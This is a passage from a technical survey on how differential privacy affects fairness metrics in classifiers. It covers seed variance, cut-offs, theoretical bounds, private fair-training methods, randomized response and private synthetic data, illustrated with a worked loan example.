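Another limitation is that the test treats the five runs as independent, although their training data overlaps. Each run leaves out a different fifth of the training data, so any two runs share three quarters of their training examples. All the models are also evaluated on the same test data. A significant result is therefore weak evidence that the gap would appear with a different sample of people, and more runs would not fix this. The uncertainty from sampling could be considerable on ACSEmployment, where only 2% of the people have vision difficulty.

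### Variation from one training run to the next

Even training without differential privacy gives different gaps each time. In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained the same network 50 times this way. Fairness, measured by the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, varied far more than overall performance. Most of the variation came from the order in which the network saw the training examples, and very little from its random starting parameters. The most recent examples have the most influence, and predictions for under-represented groups are the easiest to change.

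The noise in DP-SGD adds to this variation. The 2025 reproducibility study trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, with 500 different random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator). The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.68 points without privacy and 0.93 at ε = 4, and the difference between the best and worst runs grew from 3.6 points to 5.6. The variation was much smaller for pretrained models, at most 0.23 points.

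These figures concern overall accuracy, which can stay steady while the results for individual groups change. Berrada and colleagues trained 50 private models on the same photographs at ε = 8. Overall accuracy was between 77% and 81% for all of them, but accuracy on each class varied so much from model to model that it was unclear which class did worst. Non-private models whose training was stopped early, at about the same overall accuracy, varied much less. Some private models predicted "cat" too rarely. About 82% of the images they labelled "cat" were cats, but they recognized only about 45% of the cats. Such models tend to label too many images "dog" because they often confuse the two.

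Averaging the model's parameters over many training steps made the results for each class much steadier. It doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, which already covers every intermediate model. Replacing accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision and the true positive rate, also made the results much steadier. But this is partly because the two rates offset each other, so F1 is a poor choice for an evaluator who cares about one kind of error.

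Decisions about individuals can also be unstable even when the gap is steady. *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023) trained 5,000 private models at each privacy budget on the same medical records, changing only the random seed. At ε = 2.5, most models correctly classified one 56-year-old patient's tumour as malignant. At ε = 0.5, 58% called it malignant and 42% benign, so the patient's diagnosis depended largely on chance. In data on contraceptive choice, predictions changed between models more often for people under 30 than for people between 30 and 40. These models were logistic regressions trained with a private method other than DP-SGD, so the percentages may not carry over to DP-SGD.

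This variation lets a dishonest developer retrain until the gap looks small. The reproducibility study simulated this kind of cherry-picking for accuracy by comparing the best three of ten runs with three random runs of the same method. A t-test wrongly found an improvement in 14% of cases without privacy and 19% at ε = 0.5, instead of the expected 5%. With DP-SGD, picking a favourable seed also breaks the privacy guarantee, which requires the noise to be truly random.

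Training many models takes a lot of compute. Ganesh and colleagues suggest measuring the gap after each of the later passes through the data in a single run, because the gap varies about as much between those passes as between runs. They tested this only on models trained without differential privacy. The method could give a first warning for DP-SGD with little extra compute, but it can't yet replace repeated training.

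### Variation with the cut-off

A gap in a model's decisions is measured at one cut-off. Suppose creditworthy applicants' scores follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 10 points and an average of 60 in group a and 50 in group b.

| Cut-off | True positive rate, a | True positive rate, b | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 99.9% | 97.7% | 2 |
| 40 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 14 |
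| 55 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 38 |
| 70 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 14 |

If private training lowers every score by 15 points and the lender keeps its cut-off at 55, the gap falls from 38 points to 14, but far fewer creditworthy people in each group get a loan.

Experiments by Demelius and colleagues on Adult produced a similar case. With settings chosen by AUC and the worst clipping norm, the private model was still fairly good at ranking people by income, with an AUC of 0.81. Yet its demographic parity and equalized odds gaps were zero in all five runs and its precision was undefined, which suggests that nobody's score reached the cut-off. Judged by its decisions alone, the model would look collapsed. A lower cut-off would have produced positive predictions, and probably gaps as well.

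### A procedure for checking a gap

1. Count the positives and negatives in each group of the test data before training, and the positive predictions afterwards. Print these counts beside the rates.
2. Give a 95% interval for each group's rate and for the change in the gap. Use exact intervals for small groups, and test both models on the same people. With more than a few groups, report the double-corrected variance alongside the largest gap.
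3. Train the baseline and the private model several times with new random seeds, and report all the runs. Ten is a reasonable start, and the $16/d^2$ rule shows whether it is enough. Include the extra runs in the privacy budget.
4. Measure the gaps at the planned cut-off, at a stricter and a looser one, and at cut-offs where both models accept the same number of people.
5. If a group has no positive predictions, report its precision as undefined and say in how many runs this happened. Do the same for the true positive rate of a group without positives.
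6. Compare the whole interval with the tolerance set in advance. If the tolerance is 3 points, an increase of 20 ± 6 points clearly fails. An increase of 1 ± 6 points neither passes nor fails, and the lender needs more test data before it can decide.

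## What mathematical guarantees and fair training methods leave uncovered

Testing shows how a fairness gap changed in the models an evaluator trained, while a mathematical bound can limit the change for every private model trained the same way. Such a bound exists for accuracy, demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds, but not for predictive parity. The main methods for training models that are both private and fair also leave out predictive parity.

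### A limit on how far privacy can move a gap

*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (Mangold, Perrot and colleagues, 2023) proves an upper bound on the effect of privacy on fairness. The bound is proportional to $\sqrt{d}/n$, where $d$ is the number of model parameters and $n$ the number of training records. Doubling the records halves the bound, as does removing three quarters of the parameters.

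The proof depends on how confident the model is about each person:

1. A person's margin ρ is the model's score for the true label minus its highest score for any other label. It is positive when the model is right, and near zero for people close to the decision boundary.
2. If the parameters move by a distance $D$, a person's margin moves by at most $L\cdot D$, where $L$ depends on that person's data. Only people with a smaller margin than this can go from a correct to an incorrect prediction, or the reverse.
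3. The share of such people in a group is at most $D$ times the group's average of $L/|\rho|$.
4. If private training consists of adding noise to the finished parameters, $D$ has a known limit that holds with high probability.

Together these steps give

$$\text{change in a group's accuracy}\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{L}{|\rho|}\right]\cdot\frac{\Lambda\sqrt{32\,d\,\ln(1.25/\delta)\,\ln(2/\zeta)}}{\mu\,n\,\varepsilon}.$$

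Here Λ is the limit on how steeply the loss can change, μ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and ζ is the probability that the bound fails. The group can be any fixed set of people. For example, it can be the creditworthy applicants in group b, in which case the model's accuracy on the set is group b's true positive rate.

A few people near the boundary can raise the average substantially. If $L$ is 1 and everyone has a margin of 0.5, the average is 2. Giving one person in a hundred a margin of 0.01 raises it to about 3. The average can be infinite if margins are spread smoothly across zero, in which case this version of the bound gives no guarantee. For their numerical results, Mangold and colleagues used a tighter version that is less sensitive to tiny margins.

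They calculated it for logistic regression at ε = 1, with sex as the protected attribute. With 99% probability, the change caused by privacy is no larger than the number of points shown in the table.

| Measure | CelebA (182,339 training records) | US census survey (1,498,050 training records) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 10.4 | 0.17 |
| Equalized odds | 9.8 | 0.26 |
| Demographic parity | 9.8 | 0.26 |
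| Accuracy parity | 9.8 | 0.26 |
| Overall accuracy | 4.9 | 0.13 |

Mangold and colleagues compute these fairness figures by measuring how far each sex is from the whole population and averaging the two distances. For accuracy and acceptance rates, this gives half the gap between women and men. The bound therefore allows the demographic parity gap to change by 19.5 points on CelebA and by 0.5 points on the census data. An evaluator with a tolerance of 3 points could approve the census model from the bound alone but would learn almost nothing about the CelebA model. The private models the researchers trained followed the predicted trend, though their fairness changed less than the bound allows.

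The theorem requires a strongly convex loss. Logistic regression with a suitable penalty has one, but neural networks do not, so the theorem doesn't apply to most of the experiments on DP-SGD. Mangold and colleagues say their result would extend to neural networks if someone could bound the distance between the private and non-private parameters, which they call a challenging problem. The bound is also relative to the baseline, so if the baseline is very unfair, a private model close to it will be too.

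### Why predictive parity does not fit

To qualify for the theorem, a metric must be a weighted sum of accuracies within fixed groups, plus a constant:

$$F_k=C_k^0+\sum_{k'}C_k^{k'}\,P(\hat Y=Y\mid D_{k'}),$$

where the weights $C$ do not depend on the model. Acceptance rates have this form because they equal $p\,\mathrm{TPR}+(1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})$, where TNR is the true negative rate, and the base rate $p$ belongs to the applicants. Precision is $p\,\mathrm{TPR}$ divided by the acceptance rate, and that denominator changes with the model. Put differently, precision is an accuracy among the people whom the model accepts, and the private model and its baseline accept different people. The theorem compares two models only on the same people.

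A weaker limit still follows from a little algebra. Let $t$ and $f$ be the shares of a group that are true positives and false positives, and $q'$ the private model's acceptance rate. Then

$$\Delta\,\text{precision}=\frac{(1-\text{precision})\,\Delta t-\text{precision}\,\Delta f}{q'},$$

with the baseline's precision on the right. If privacy changes the decision for a share $s$ of the group, precision can change by at most $s/q'$.

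This limit is useful when the model accepts many people but nearly useless when it accepts few. Suppose the baseline accepts 10 of 1,000 applicants, all of whom repay, and the private model accepts 10 more, all of whom default. Accuracy and the acceptance rate each change by 1 percentage point, but precision falls from 100% to 50%. If the private model accepted half the applicants, changing 10 decisions could move precision by at most 2 points.

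### Exact and approximate fairness

According to *Differentially Private and Fair Deep Learning* (Tran, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2020), Rachel Cummings and colleagues showed in 2019 that no classifier can satisfy differential privacy with δ = 0 and meet equal opportunity exactly while being more accurate than one that gives everyone the same prediction.

Differential privacy with δ = 0 conflicts with exact fairness because replacing one training record changes the probability of producing any given model by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. A model that training can produce from one dataset therefore has a nonzero probability of being produced from any other dataset of the same size. A procedure that must always be exactly fair can then produce only models that would be fair on every possible dataset. If a model treats two people from different groups differently, its true positive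 rates will differ on a dataset where the creditworthy members of each group all resemble the person from that group. Only models that treat everyone alike are therefore fair on every dataset.

The impossibility argument fails if training is allowed to produce an unfair model with a small probability. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2019) prove that private training can then come close to equalized odds, and closer with more data. Exact equality is rarely the goal in practice, since an evaluator can't distinguish a gap of zero from a very small one. Mangold and colleagues consider the cases behind such impossibility results unrealistic.

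### Training for privacy and fairness together

Several methods add a fairness requirement to private training, using each person's group label to measure and reduce a chosen gap between groups. DPSGD-Global-Adapt does not need these labels.

Jagielski and colleagues enforce equalized odds. Their simpler method corrects a finished model:

1. Train a model without using group membership.
2. Count the four combinations of true label and prediction in each group, and add noise to the counts.
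3. Use the noisy counts to find, for each group, the probabilities of overturning a decision that equalize the error rates at the lowest cost in accuracy.
4. Overturn new decisions at random with these probabilities.

The private lender has true positive rates of 70% in group a and 50% in group b, and false positive rates of 20% and 10%. If we ignore the added noise, the best solution cancels about 110 of the 450 acceptances in group a. In group b, it accepts about 44 of the 780 people the model had refused, and 36 of those 44 will default. Both groups end up with a true positive rate of 53% and a false positive rate of 15%.

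| Gap in points | Private lender | After equalizing error rates |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 6 |
| Demographic parity | 23 | 8 |
| Equalized odds | 20 | 0 |
| Predictive parity | 10 | 18 |

Only about 8 more creditworthy people in group b get a loan, while 86 in group a lose theirs. Precision in group a stays at 78%, because cancelling acceptances at random doesn't change the share of creditworthy people among those still accepted. In group b it drops from 68% to 60%. A predictive parity gap was unavoidable, because the impossibility proofs show that groups with equal error rates and unequal base rates can't have equal precision.

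The privacy noise matters little here. Changing one person's group alters two of the counts by one each, so at ε = 1 the usual Laplace noise would typically shift each count by about two people, less than 1% of the 300 creditworthy applicants in group b. The theoretical bound scales the same way. Apart from logarithmic factors, the remaining violation is proportional to 1/(εn), where n is the number of people in the smallest combination of group and true label.

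The correction needs each applicant's group at decision time, which the law may forbid. Jagielski and colleagues' other method avoids this by treating training as a game in which a learner proposes classifiers and an auditor penalizes unequal error rates, both acting on noisy information. The bound on the fairness violation is larger for this method and falls only with the square root of the number of records. This bound also includes a term $1/B$, where $B$ limits the auditor's penalty. Raising $B$ lowers this term but raises the bound on the model's error.

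Tran and colleagues build the penalty into neural network training. Their 2020 method minimizes

$$J(\theta)+\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big|\mu_i(\text{everyone})-\mu_i(\text{group})\big| ,$$

where $J$ is the ordinary loss and μ is a quantity such as the average prediction. Training alternates between adjusting the parameters θ and raising each multiplier $\lambda_i$ while its violation persists. Clipping and noise affect only the terms that depend on group membership. The user chooses accuracy parity, demographic parity or equalized odds. The table compares an ordinary network with the private and fair one at ε = 1, with gaps between women and men in points.

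| Dataset | Metric enforced | Gap in that metric | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Accuracy parity | 11.4 → 6.1 | 84.8% → 78.2% |
| Adult | Demographic parity | 18.1 → 1.9 | 84.8% → 79.9% |
| Adult | Equalized odds | 9.4 → 4.4 | 84.8% → 84.1% |
| COMPAS | Accuracy parity | 2.4 → 3.1 | 68.3% → 67.1% |
| COMPAS | Demographic parity | 12.1 → 9.8 | 68.3% → 66.7% |
| COMPAS | Equalized odds | 11.8 → 11.5 | 68.3% → 67.7% |

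Each row describes a different fair model, and Tran and colleagues report only the gap that the model was trained to reduce. Readers therefore can't tell what happened to equalized odds in the Adult model with a demographic parity gap of 1.9 points. The first Adult model's accuracy is 78%, not far above the roughly 75% a model would get by predicting that nobody has a high income. On COMPAS the method did little, and the accuracy gap rose, but by much less than it varied between runs.

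In further experiments, accuracy fell slightly as the privacy budget grew. The larger budget meant less noise, which made the fairness penalty more effective and so reduced accuracy. If a model trained for both privacy and fairness gains accuracy at a smaller budget, an evaluator should therefore check whether its fairness got worse.

Lowy, Razaviyayn and Gupta (2022), in *Stochastic Differentially Private and Fair Learning*, use a different penalty, which measures how much a prediction reveals about a person's group:

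$$\sum_{j,r}\frac{P(\hat Y=j,\,A=r)^2}{P(\hat Y=j)\,P(A=r)}-1 .$$

The penalty is zero exactly when demographic parity holds. For yes-or-no predictions and two groups of equal size, it equals the squared demographic parity gap divided by $4q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the overall acceptance rate. It would be 0.059 for the private lender, which has a gap of 23 percentage points and an acceptance rate of 33.5%. Calculating it separately for each true label gives a penalty for equalized odds.

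The method works on small batches and comes with a proof that training converges. Lowy and colleagues tested it with logistic regression on four tabular datasets at privacy budgets from 0.5 to 9. At equal accuracy, they report average improvements of 80% in demographic parity violation over Tran and colleagues' method and 97% in equalized odds violation. For a network with 1.6 million parameters that predicts age from photographs, they needed budgets of 10 to 100 for stable results. The earlier methods mostly predicted the same age group for everyone on this task.

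They plot test error against only the one fairness violation that training penalized. They note in a footnote that the method can't handle calibration error or the false discovery rate (one minus precision). This exclusion resembles the one in Mangold and colleagues' theorem, since both metrics are calculated on people grouped by the model's prediction.

In *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025), Say, Denis and Pinot enforce demographic parity after private training. They first train a private model that estimates the probability of each label. Then they use a separate set of $N$ records without labels to find how much to raise or lower each label's score for each group, adding noise to the group sizes and to the gradients. Demographic parity makes this possible because it doesn't depend on true labels. If the target gap is ρ, the expected gap is at most

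$$\rho+C\,\frac{\log N}{\sqrt N} .$$

Without privacy, the best known methods achieve the same rate except for the logarithm. On Adult, $N$ is about 9,800 and the fraction is 0.09. The guarantee multiplies this fraction by a constant $C$ whose value is unknown, so it may be too loose to help at this size. In experiments at ε = 0.5 and ε = 1, the method had lower error than Tran's and Lowy's methods at comparable or smaller demographic parity gaps. Say and colleagues report only accuracy and demographic parity, and leave equalized odds to future work.

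| Method | What ε protects | Metric enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | Group membership, in some versions all data | Equalized odds |
| Tran and colleagues | Group membership | Accuracy parity, demographic parity or equalized odds |
| Lowy and colleagues | Group membership, or all data with more noise | Demographic parity or equalized odds |
| Say and colleagues | All data | Demographic parity |

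A privacy budget that protects only group membership is not comparable with the same budget in DP-SGD. Protecting group membership hides whether a training record belongs to a woman or a man, but the model could still reveal that person's income.

### What happens to the other metrics

The lender's predictive parity gap grew when it equalized error rates. Enforcing demographic parity causes a similar conflict, and base rates alone show how large it must be. If both groups have the same acceptance rate $q$, then

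$$p_a-p_b=q\,(\text{precision}_a-\text{precision}_b)+(1-q)(r_a-r_b),$$

where $r$ is the share of refused people whose true label is positive. The right side is a weighted average of two differences, so at least one of them must be as large as the difference in base rates. On Adult, about 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes. Every model that equalizes acceptance rates on this dataset therefore has a gap of about 20 points or more, either in precision or in how often a negative prediction is wrong. The non-private Adult model of Demelius and colleagues had a predictive parity gap of only 2 points. Tran, Lowy and Say and their colleagues all enforced demographic parity between women and men on Adult, and none of them reported either quantity.

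*Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) tests five fairness methods and, for an artificial dataset, reports accuracy for each combination of group and true label. These accuracies and the dataset's base rates, set by design at 90% and 50%, are enough to calculate all four gaps. The table shows the gaps, in percentage points, for decision trees trained without differential privacy.

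| Fairness method | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | Predictive parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 0 | 41 | 54 | 5 |
| Synthetic training records | 84% | 16 | 23 | 42 | 4 |
| Fairness constraint during training | 85% | 6 | 31 | 33 | 7 |
| Calibrated equalized odds, after training | 57% | 36 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

All three methods narrowed the demographic parity and equalized odds gaps and widened the accuracy gap. Adjusting the predictions after training closed the first two gaps completely, but only because the model then gave about 95% of people the positive label regardless of their group or true label. Its predictive parity gap therefore equals the difference in base rates between the groups. Adding a constraint during training had a similar but less extreme effect and slightly increased the predictive parity gap. The smaller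 group has only about 50 people with a negative label in the whole dataset, so its false positive rate and the equalized odds gap are uncertain.

To separate the effects of privacy and fair training, an evaluator needs four models: one with neither, one with only privacy, one with only fair training, and one with both. If only the first and last are compared, a benefit from the fairness method can hide a harm from privacy. The evaluator should test all four on every chosen metric, including those the fairness method doesn't enforce.

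### How fairness methods change what a model leaks

Suleymanov and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether making a model fairer exposes some groups' data. They used membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a person's record was in the training set; guessing would succeed 50% of the time. They ran the attacks separately for each combination of group and true label, on six real datasets and the artificial one.

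The models leaked more about smaller subgroups, with or without a fairness method, and no method reduced leakage in every case. The fairness constraint applied during training worked best for random forests but poorly for decision trees and neural networks. Calibrated equalized odds made the attacks perform close to random guessing, but it lowered accuracy by unpredictable amounts for some subgroups. The fairness methods usually changed overall accuracy by no more than 3 points but could change a single subgroup's accuracy by up to 33.

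Differential privacy brought the attacks' success close to 50% for most subgroups, whichever fairness method was used with it, but often by making the model much worse. On bank marketing data, it lowered the true positive rate of random forests without a fairness method by 55 points for people under 25 and by 43 for older people, to below 5% in both groups. The gap between the groups must have shrunk from at least 8 points to less than 5. Suleymanov and colleagues warn that such improvements in fairness often reflect a worse model.

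On COMPAS, the protection was less even. The paper describes one subgroup, white defendants with the favourable label, as poorly protected at ε = 3 and ε = 5, and says the other subgroups stayed protected at every budget. Its detailed results contradict the second claim, because at ε = 3 the attacks also did noticeably better than guessing on white defendants with the other label, in all five versions of the model.

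That doesn't break the privacy guarantee, which at ε = 3 and δ = 0 allows an attack on a single record to succeed up to 95% of the time. However, the stated budgets may be too low for some of the combined models. When a fairness method creates synthetic records from real ones before private training, one person's data can influence many training records, and a budget calculated per training record no longer covers that person.

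## Evaluating models when the noise is added to the data before training

DP-SGD requires a developer who holds the true records and adds noise during training. Some organizations can't ask people to trust them with their true records, or want to share data instead of a model, so they use methods that add noise before training. Either each person randomizes their own answers before sending them, or a data holder releases artificial records produced by a differentially private procedure. A developer can then train any model on the noisy data in the usual way.

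### Randomized response

Under local differential privacy, the data collector never sees the true values. Whatever report a person sends, no true value makes that report more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely as another true value does. The simplest method is randomized response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for awkward survey questions. With two groups, each person reports their true group with probability

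$$p=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}+1}$$

and the other group otherwise. This probability is 55% at ε = 0.2, 73% at ε = 1 and almost 100% at ε = 8.

The lender's model has true positive rates of 70% and 50% and false positive rates of 20% and 10% for the two groups. If 1,000 applicants from each group report their group at ε = 1.1, so that p is 75%, about 250 members of each group are recorded as belonging to the other. This makes the recorded groups, and the model's results for them, more alike than the true groups and their results.

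| Gap in points | True groups | Recorded groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Demographic parity | 23.0 | 11.5 |
| Equalized odds | 20.0 | 9.5 |
| Predictive parity | 9.6 | 4.4 |

Every gap shrinks by about half, although the lender's decisions have not changed. Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, prove that for a model that doesn't use the reported group, the gap between recorded groups is zero if and only if the gap between true groups is zero. This holds for all four metrics in the table. A nonzero gap looks smaller than it is.

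An evaluator who knows p can undo the blurring. The lender expects to accept 392.5 people recorded as group a and 277.5 recorded as group b. The number of accepted people who truly belong to group a is then

$$\frac{0.75\times 392.5-0.25\times 277.5}{0.75-0.25}=450 .$$

The same calculation recovers the other counts, but it magnifies sampling error. Mozannar and colleagues prove an error bound for equalized odds that is about 44 times as large at ε = 0.1 as at ε = 1.

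The guarantee about zero gaps fails if the model uses the reported group. Suppose the lender closes the 11.5-point gap in recorded acceptance rates by accepting 115 more people, chosen at random from the refused applicants recorded as group b. About 22 of them really belong to group a. The recorded gap is now zero, but the true acceptance rates are 47% and 31%, a gap of 16 points.

### What a model learns from noisy groups

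Noise on the group attribute also changes the model, because the reported group is less predictive of a person's label. Makhlouf and Arcolezi (2024), in *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy*, analyse this under the simple assumption that, for each combination of group and other attributes, the model predicts whichever label is more common in the training data. They tested their theory partly on artificial datasets. The example below is one of these, scaled to 500 people per group and presented as a loan decision.

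| Credit history | a: would repay | a: would default | b: would repay | b: would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30 | 240 | 0 | 30 |
| Fair | 170 | 30 | 170 | 270 |
| Good | 30 | 0 | 30 | 0 |

A model trained on the true groups accepts applicants with a fair history if they are in group a and refuses them if they are in group b, because most of those in group b would default. At ε = 0.2, many members of group a report that they are in group b. Among people with a fair history who are recorded as group b, about 170 would repay and 162 would default, so a model trained on the reported groups accepts them all. The acceptance rate in group b rises from 6% to 94%, while the rate in group a stays at 46%.

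| Gap in points | Trained on true groups | Trained on noisy groups |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 22 | 42 |
| Demographic parity | 40 | 48 |
| Equal opportunity | 72 | 13 |
| Equalized odds | 72 | 79 |
| Predictive parity | 13 | 44 |

Only the equal opportunity gap narrows. The demographic parity gap changes direction and grows. Makhlouf and Arcolezi measured 39 and 46 points with random forests, close to the calculated 40 and 48. Equalized odds gets worse because the model now accepts 90% of the defaulters in group b.

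Both columns of the table compare true groups. Makhlouf and Arcolezi insist on this because a deployed model will probably receive true data, even if it was trained on noisy data. If the lender will receive only noisy reports, the evaluator should test the model on noisy reports but still sort the results by true group.

Their theorems give conditions under which noise can't do this kind of damage.

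| Metric | Condition | Effect of noise on the group attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity among people with the same other attributes | None beyond the majority assumption | The gap never grows or changes direction |
| Demographic parity overall | Group is unrelated to the other attributes, and no reversals | The gap never grows or changes direction |
| Demographic parity overall | Group is related to the other attributes, and no reversals | The gap shifts in favour of the group with the lower base rates, possibly past zero |
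| Equal opportunity | People with the same other attributes have the same base rate in both groups | The gap never grows or changes direction |

"No reversals" means that the same group has a lower or equal base rate at every level of the other attributes. The loan example meets this condition, but credit history is related to group, so only the third row applies. In real data, attributes such as postcode or income are nearly always related to group, so the third row is the most realistic, although it is also the least reassuring.

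The equal opportunity theorem doesn't explain improvements in equal opportunity where they occur. If people with the same attributes repay equally often in both groups, a model that predicts the majority outcome already treats the groups alike, and noise on the group attribute changes none of its decisions. None of the theorems covers the accuracy gap or predictive parity.

On real data, Makhlouf and Arcolezi mostly found smaller gaps. The demographic parity gap fell from 21 points to 15 on COMPAS and from 13 to 9 on LSAC. On COMPAS, the gap shrank because the model labelled fewer non-black defendants low-risk, while the rate for black defendants stayed the same. On Adult, women's acceptance rate rose from 91% to 93% and men's didn't change. Both changes improved demographic parity, but the disadvantaged group gained only on Adult.

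The results on German credit data were unstable. Women repaid more often than men among applicants with a troubled credit history (89% versus 79%) and less often among other applicants (59% versus 68%), so the data violate the "no reversals" condition. An evaluator can check for such reversals before adding any noise.

### Experiments that found no disparate impact

The best-known experiments on local differential privacy and fairness are by Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*. They used three datasets:

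- Adult, with 45,849 people and an income cut-off of $26,000 instead of $50,000, comparing women and men
- ACSCoverage, with 98,739 Texans, to predict public health insurance, comparing people with and without a disability
- LSAC, with 20,427 law students, comparing black students with all others

In each dataset, they randomized four attributes of the training records, including the one that defines the groups, and left the test records unchanged. They tried seven mechanisms, including randomized response for attributes with more than two values, at total privacy budgets from 0.25 to 50. They trained gradient-boosted decision trees with the same settings as the non-private baseline and averaged the results over 20 runs.

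Fairness improved slightly on most measures. On Adult at ε = 0.25, the ratio of women's to men's acceptance rates rose from 0.44 to about 0.48, and the demographic parity gap fell from 37 points to about 34. The gap in true positive rates also narrowed, while accuracy and similar measures fell by only about 1%. The exception was the accuracy gap on ACSCoverage, which grew from 17 points to 30 with every mechanism. Arcolezi and colleagues point out that the increase favours the disadvantaged group. It is still a disparate impact on accuracy, the metric Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used in 2019, so the paper's title is too broad.

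Part of the improvement comes from how the researchers divided the privacy budget. Their preferred method gives each attribute a share proportional to its number of possible values. On Adult, gender has 2 values, race 5, native country 41 and age 74, so gender gets 2/122 of the budget. At a total of ε = 1, a person using randomized response reports their true gender with a probability of 50.4%, practically a coin flip. Even at ε = 50, the probability is only 69%. With this method, the fairness gains on Adult persisted at every budget, as one would expect if the model had hardly any information about gender.

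Evaluators should therefore add a second non-private baseline, trained without the group attribute. If it has the same fairness gaps as the private model, the developer could have achieved the same fairness by deleting that attribute. The privacy budget also isn't comparable with DP-SGD's, because it covers only the four randomized attributes.

Ghoukasian and Asoodeh (2025), in *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy*, ask which mechanism makes the recorded groups' base rates most alike. In the optimal mechanism for two groups, members of the larger group report their group by coin flip at every ε, and members of the smaller group report theirs truthfully with probability $1-e^{-\varepsilon}/2$, or 82% at ε = 1. They also prove that more similar base rates in the training data lead to a smaller demographic parity gap, but only for classifiers that are equally accurate, predict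 positives at the overall base rate, and can't be improved on accuracy or demographic parity without getting worse on the other.

In their experiments on LSAC, the mechanism nearly halved the gaps in acceptance rate and true positive rate between women and men. The two groups have almost equal base rates in LSAC, so these gaps were probably small to begin with. On German credit data at ε = 1, they compared the mechanism with a fairness method that reweights the training records and offers no privacy. Both methods had a true positive rate gap of 19.7 points, but the average of the true and false positive rate gaps was 20.6 points for the private method and 17.2 for the other. This implies false positive rate gaps of about 21 and 15 points. The uncertainty is large, but equal opportunity alone would miss such a difference because it compares only true positive rates.

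Their figures for a bank marketing dataset can't all be right, though they seem to show an even clearer disagreement. The reweighting method has a reported true positive rate gap of 8.6 points and an average gap of 2.3, but the average of two gaps must be at least half the larger one, which would be 4.3 points here.

### Private synthetic data

To make private synthetic data, a data holder fits a generator to the real records under differential privacy and publishes artificial records sampled from it. The privacy guarantee holds however those records are later used, but the generator can change a group's size, its base rate, or the relation between its attributes and the label before anyone trains a classifier.

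*Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) compared three synthetic data generators on census, hospital, shopping and image data. PrivBayes, which uses noisy counts, made small groups larger and large groups smaller. PATE-GAN, in which several neural networks vote on whether a record looks real, did the opposite. DP-WGAN, a neural network trained with DP-SGD, had mixed effects.

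PrivBayes inflates the counts of small groups on average because it replaces negative noisy counts with zero. If a category contains 5 people and the Laplace noise has a scale of 20, the average count after this correction is about 13. A category with 5,000 people keeps its size on average.

Having more members in the synthetic data did not protect a minority group. Ganev and colleagues trained logistic regressions on the synthetic records and tested them on real ones. Accuracy generally fell more, or varied more, for small groups, including under PrivBayes. An evaluator who checked only how well the synthetic data represented each group would have missed these differences in accuracy.

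At ε ≤ 0.1, PATE-GAN also created a relationship between sex and the label. The real data had none, because the researchers had given women and men equal base rates. A classifier trained on the synthetic data could acquire a demographic parity gap that the real data do not justify. Ganev and colleagues did not test for this. They measured accuracy by group, and precision and recall by class, and left other fairness metrics to future work.

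In a newer benchmark, *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) measured several fairness gaps on the same classifiers. They used AIM and MST, two generators that build synthetic data from noisy counts, at twelve privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20. They trained three kinds of classifier on synthetic versions of Adult, COMPAS, income data from Utah and an artificial dataset, with 20 random seeds each, and tested them on real records. They then applied eight fairness methods, some to the data, some during training and some to the finished model's predictions.

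The table shows the average effect of adding a fairness method to a classifier trained on AIM's data, over about 21,000 paired comparisons.

| Gap | Average change in points | Share of comparisons in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +2.0 | 40% |
| Equal opportunity | −11.9 | 73% |
| Demographic parity | −8.8 | 74% |

The methods reduced the two gaps that most of them target and slightly increased the accuracy gap. The confidence intervals are very narrow, but they are calculated as if thousands of runs on four datasets were independent, so they are a poor guide to results on a fifth dataset. With MST, reweighting the Adult data improved demographic parity but could worsen equal opportunity.

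Angelozzi and Arcolezi recommend adjusting the finished model's predictions, which gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness. Their statistical comparison used only equal opportunity and demographic parity as fairness metrics, so it doesn't establish that these adjustments are best for the accuracy gap. They also did not measure full equalized odds or any metric based on calibration, and their fairness results omit precision.

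In the main experiments, these adjustments used a separate set of real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover. The researchers repeated the test with synthetic records and reached the same conclusion, though the noise had more influence below ε = 1.

### Three private methods on the same comments

The effect of privacy can also differ between methods on the same data. Noe, Herskind and Søgaard (2022), in *Exploring the Unfairness of DP-SGD Across Settings*, trained models to detect toxic comments in CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled with the group they target, such as Muslims, women or white people. They compared eight target groups and three private methods:

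- principal component analysis (PCA), which compresses the text features before a neural network uses them
- logistic regression
- Group-DRO, a neural network trained to minimize the loss of the worst-off group

Their main metric, Unequal Risk, is the largest difference in performance between any two groups. Another metric divides each group's rate of positive predictions by the group's base rate, then compares the results. For the lender with acceptance rates of 45% and 22% and base rates of 50% and 30%, the results are 0.90 and 0.73, and the ratio of the smaller to the larger is 0.81. Without the adjustment for base rates, the ratio would be 0.49.

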